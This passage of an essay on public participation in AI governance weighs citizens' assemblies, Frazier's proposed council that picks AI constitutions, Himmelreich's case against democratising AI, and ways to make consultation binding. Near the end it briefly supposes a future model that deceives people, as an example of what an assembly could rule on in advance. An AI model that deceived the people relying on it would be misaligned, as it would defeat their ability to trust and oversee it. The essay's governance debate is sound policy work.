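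Rose also claims that consultation restores trust, citing Tang's figures for Taiwan, where citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But crowds of protesters occupied the legislature in 2014, and Taiwan's early response to Covid-19 in 2020 was unusually successful, so the digital tools can account for only part of the rise.

The purpose of an AI tool matters more than its sophistication. In Seoul, 50 randomly chosen residents deliberated on climate policy with the help of AI that sorted comments from other citizens, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. The residents could ignore a bad summary. Singapore's Habermolt system instead builds an agent that learns a user's views and argues for them in online debates. Users can correct their agents but no longer debate for themselves, so they miss the chance to be persuaded by a good counterargument. In the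 Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to going further and simulating citizens instead of asking them. A simulation can predict a person's opinion, but that person has not consented to anything.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. To give these choices commercial weight, the federal government would buy only models that followed one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would analyse the candidates and could recall the council if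 models changed.

A developer could refuse, but it would lose federal contracts. This gives the council more power than OpenAI's participants had and requires little new bureaucracy. But the council would have to choose among other people's drafts, after training based on material from government and industry experts. It would also have no say over whether a company should build the next model, because a constitution governs how a model behaves. Frazier's purchasing condition could cover that decision too, if the government refused to buy from companies that broke a release threshold set by citizens.

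Austin says AI governance must at minimum be representative, transparent and accountable. The table applies these three requirements to existing procedures and to ones that developers or reformers have proposed.

| | Representative | Transparent | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Partly: 19 countries, English readers only | Partly: OpenAI published the data, but its reviewers met in private | No: OpenAI decides |
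| Embedded evaluators | No: companies choose them | Depends on what they may publish | Mainly to their own organisation and the company |
| Taiwan's assembly | Yes, by statistical matching | Yes, on the proposals | Legislators answered to voters for the law |
| Frazier's council | Yes, for the United States | Depends on publication of the analysis | Indirectly, through the government that buys the models |
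| Landemore's global assembly | Yes, if people everywhere can take part freely | Depends on how the AI summaries work | No: voters cannot remove its members |

Elected legislatures are the most accountable option, and an assembly is the most representative. An assembly that advises a legislature combines these strengths, provided the legislature has to respond to the advice.

### The case against democratising AI

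The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes broad public participation in decisions about AI in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that many uses of AI don't involve the kind of power that needs democratic approval, and that participation duplicates the work of legislatures and agencies. He adds that it takes time and money, which some people can spare more easily than others, and that participants can overlook moral problems that affect people who aren't taking part. He also considers participation the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make public administration more democratic.

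His first reason is convincing for an AI that recommends films, but much less so for a model that could disable a hospital in another country, because the patients never agreed to that risk. Organisers can partly make up for unequal resources by paying members and providing childcare, as many assemblies do. Oversights are harder to prevent. A perfectly representative American assembly might still vote for a policy that benefits Americans and harms Kenyans, and only a wider membership or legal rights for outsiders would protect the Kenyans.

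The claim about duplication depends on whether existing institutions can act. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the 2026 midterm elections. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, a strong law might need the support of 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks some measures could win that much support, such as protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents to Congress.

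An assembly would not change those numbers directly, but it could show Republicans what their voters think after hearing both sides, which is more useful than a poll. Himmelreich is right, though, that existing institutions would still make any binding rules.

Participation can also be just for show. Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), and point out that participation is often simply work. For example, companies routinely pay people to rank a chatbot's answers when they train models. OpenAI had a real interest in the public's views and published its data for others to use, but the same ranking task could easily produce good publicity and useful training data without giving anybody a say.

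To make participants' recommendations harder to ignore, a company or government could announce before consulting outsiders which decision is still open, promise a written answer to each recommendation, and let participants judge that answer in public. These rules would expose an organiser who ignores people, but an organiser willing to be exposed, as Iceland's parliament was, could still do so.

Secrecy need not keep citizens out of safety decisions. They can decide how much risk from a pathogen to accept without seeing instructions for making it. When a question requires secret evidence, they could see it under restrictions. American courts can show classified documents to jurors in espionage trials without requiring them to have security clearances. Companies might still exaggerate what has to stay secret, so someone independent would have to review their claims.

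A deeper difficulty, Barkett argues, is that people can deliberate about a trade-off only if somebody can describe it, and developers themselves do not know what their next systems will be able to do. An assembly on nuclear waste can learn how long the waste stays radioactive, while one on a future model might hear three experts give incompatible accounts of the danger. Barkett takes this as a reason to design new kinds of forum rather than give up on deliberation, and suggests that forums should identify the points where developers could still change course.

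A citizens' assembly could make conditional decisions about safety. Its members could decide what should happen if a model deceives people, how sure developers must be before they continue, and who should pay if the developers are wrong, even though they cannot say whether an unbuilt model will deceive anyone. They could also decide what would count as the "extremely strong case" for control that OpenAI described to the New York City Council, and what a company must do when its experts cannot agree on whether it has made that case.
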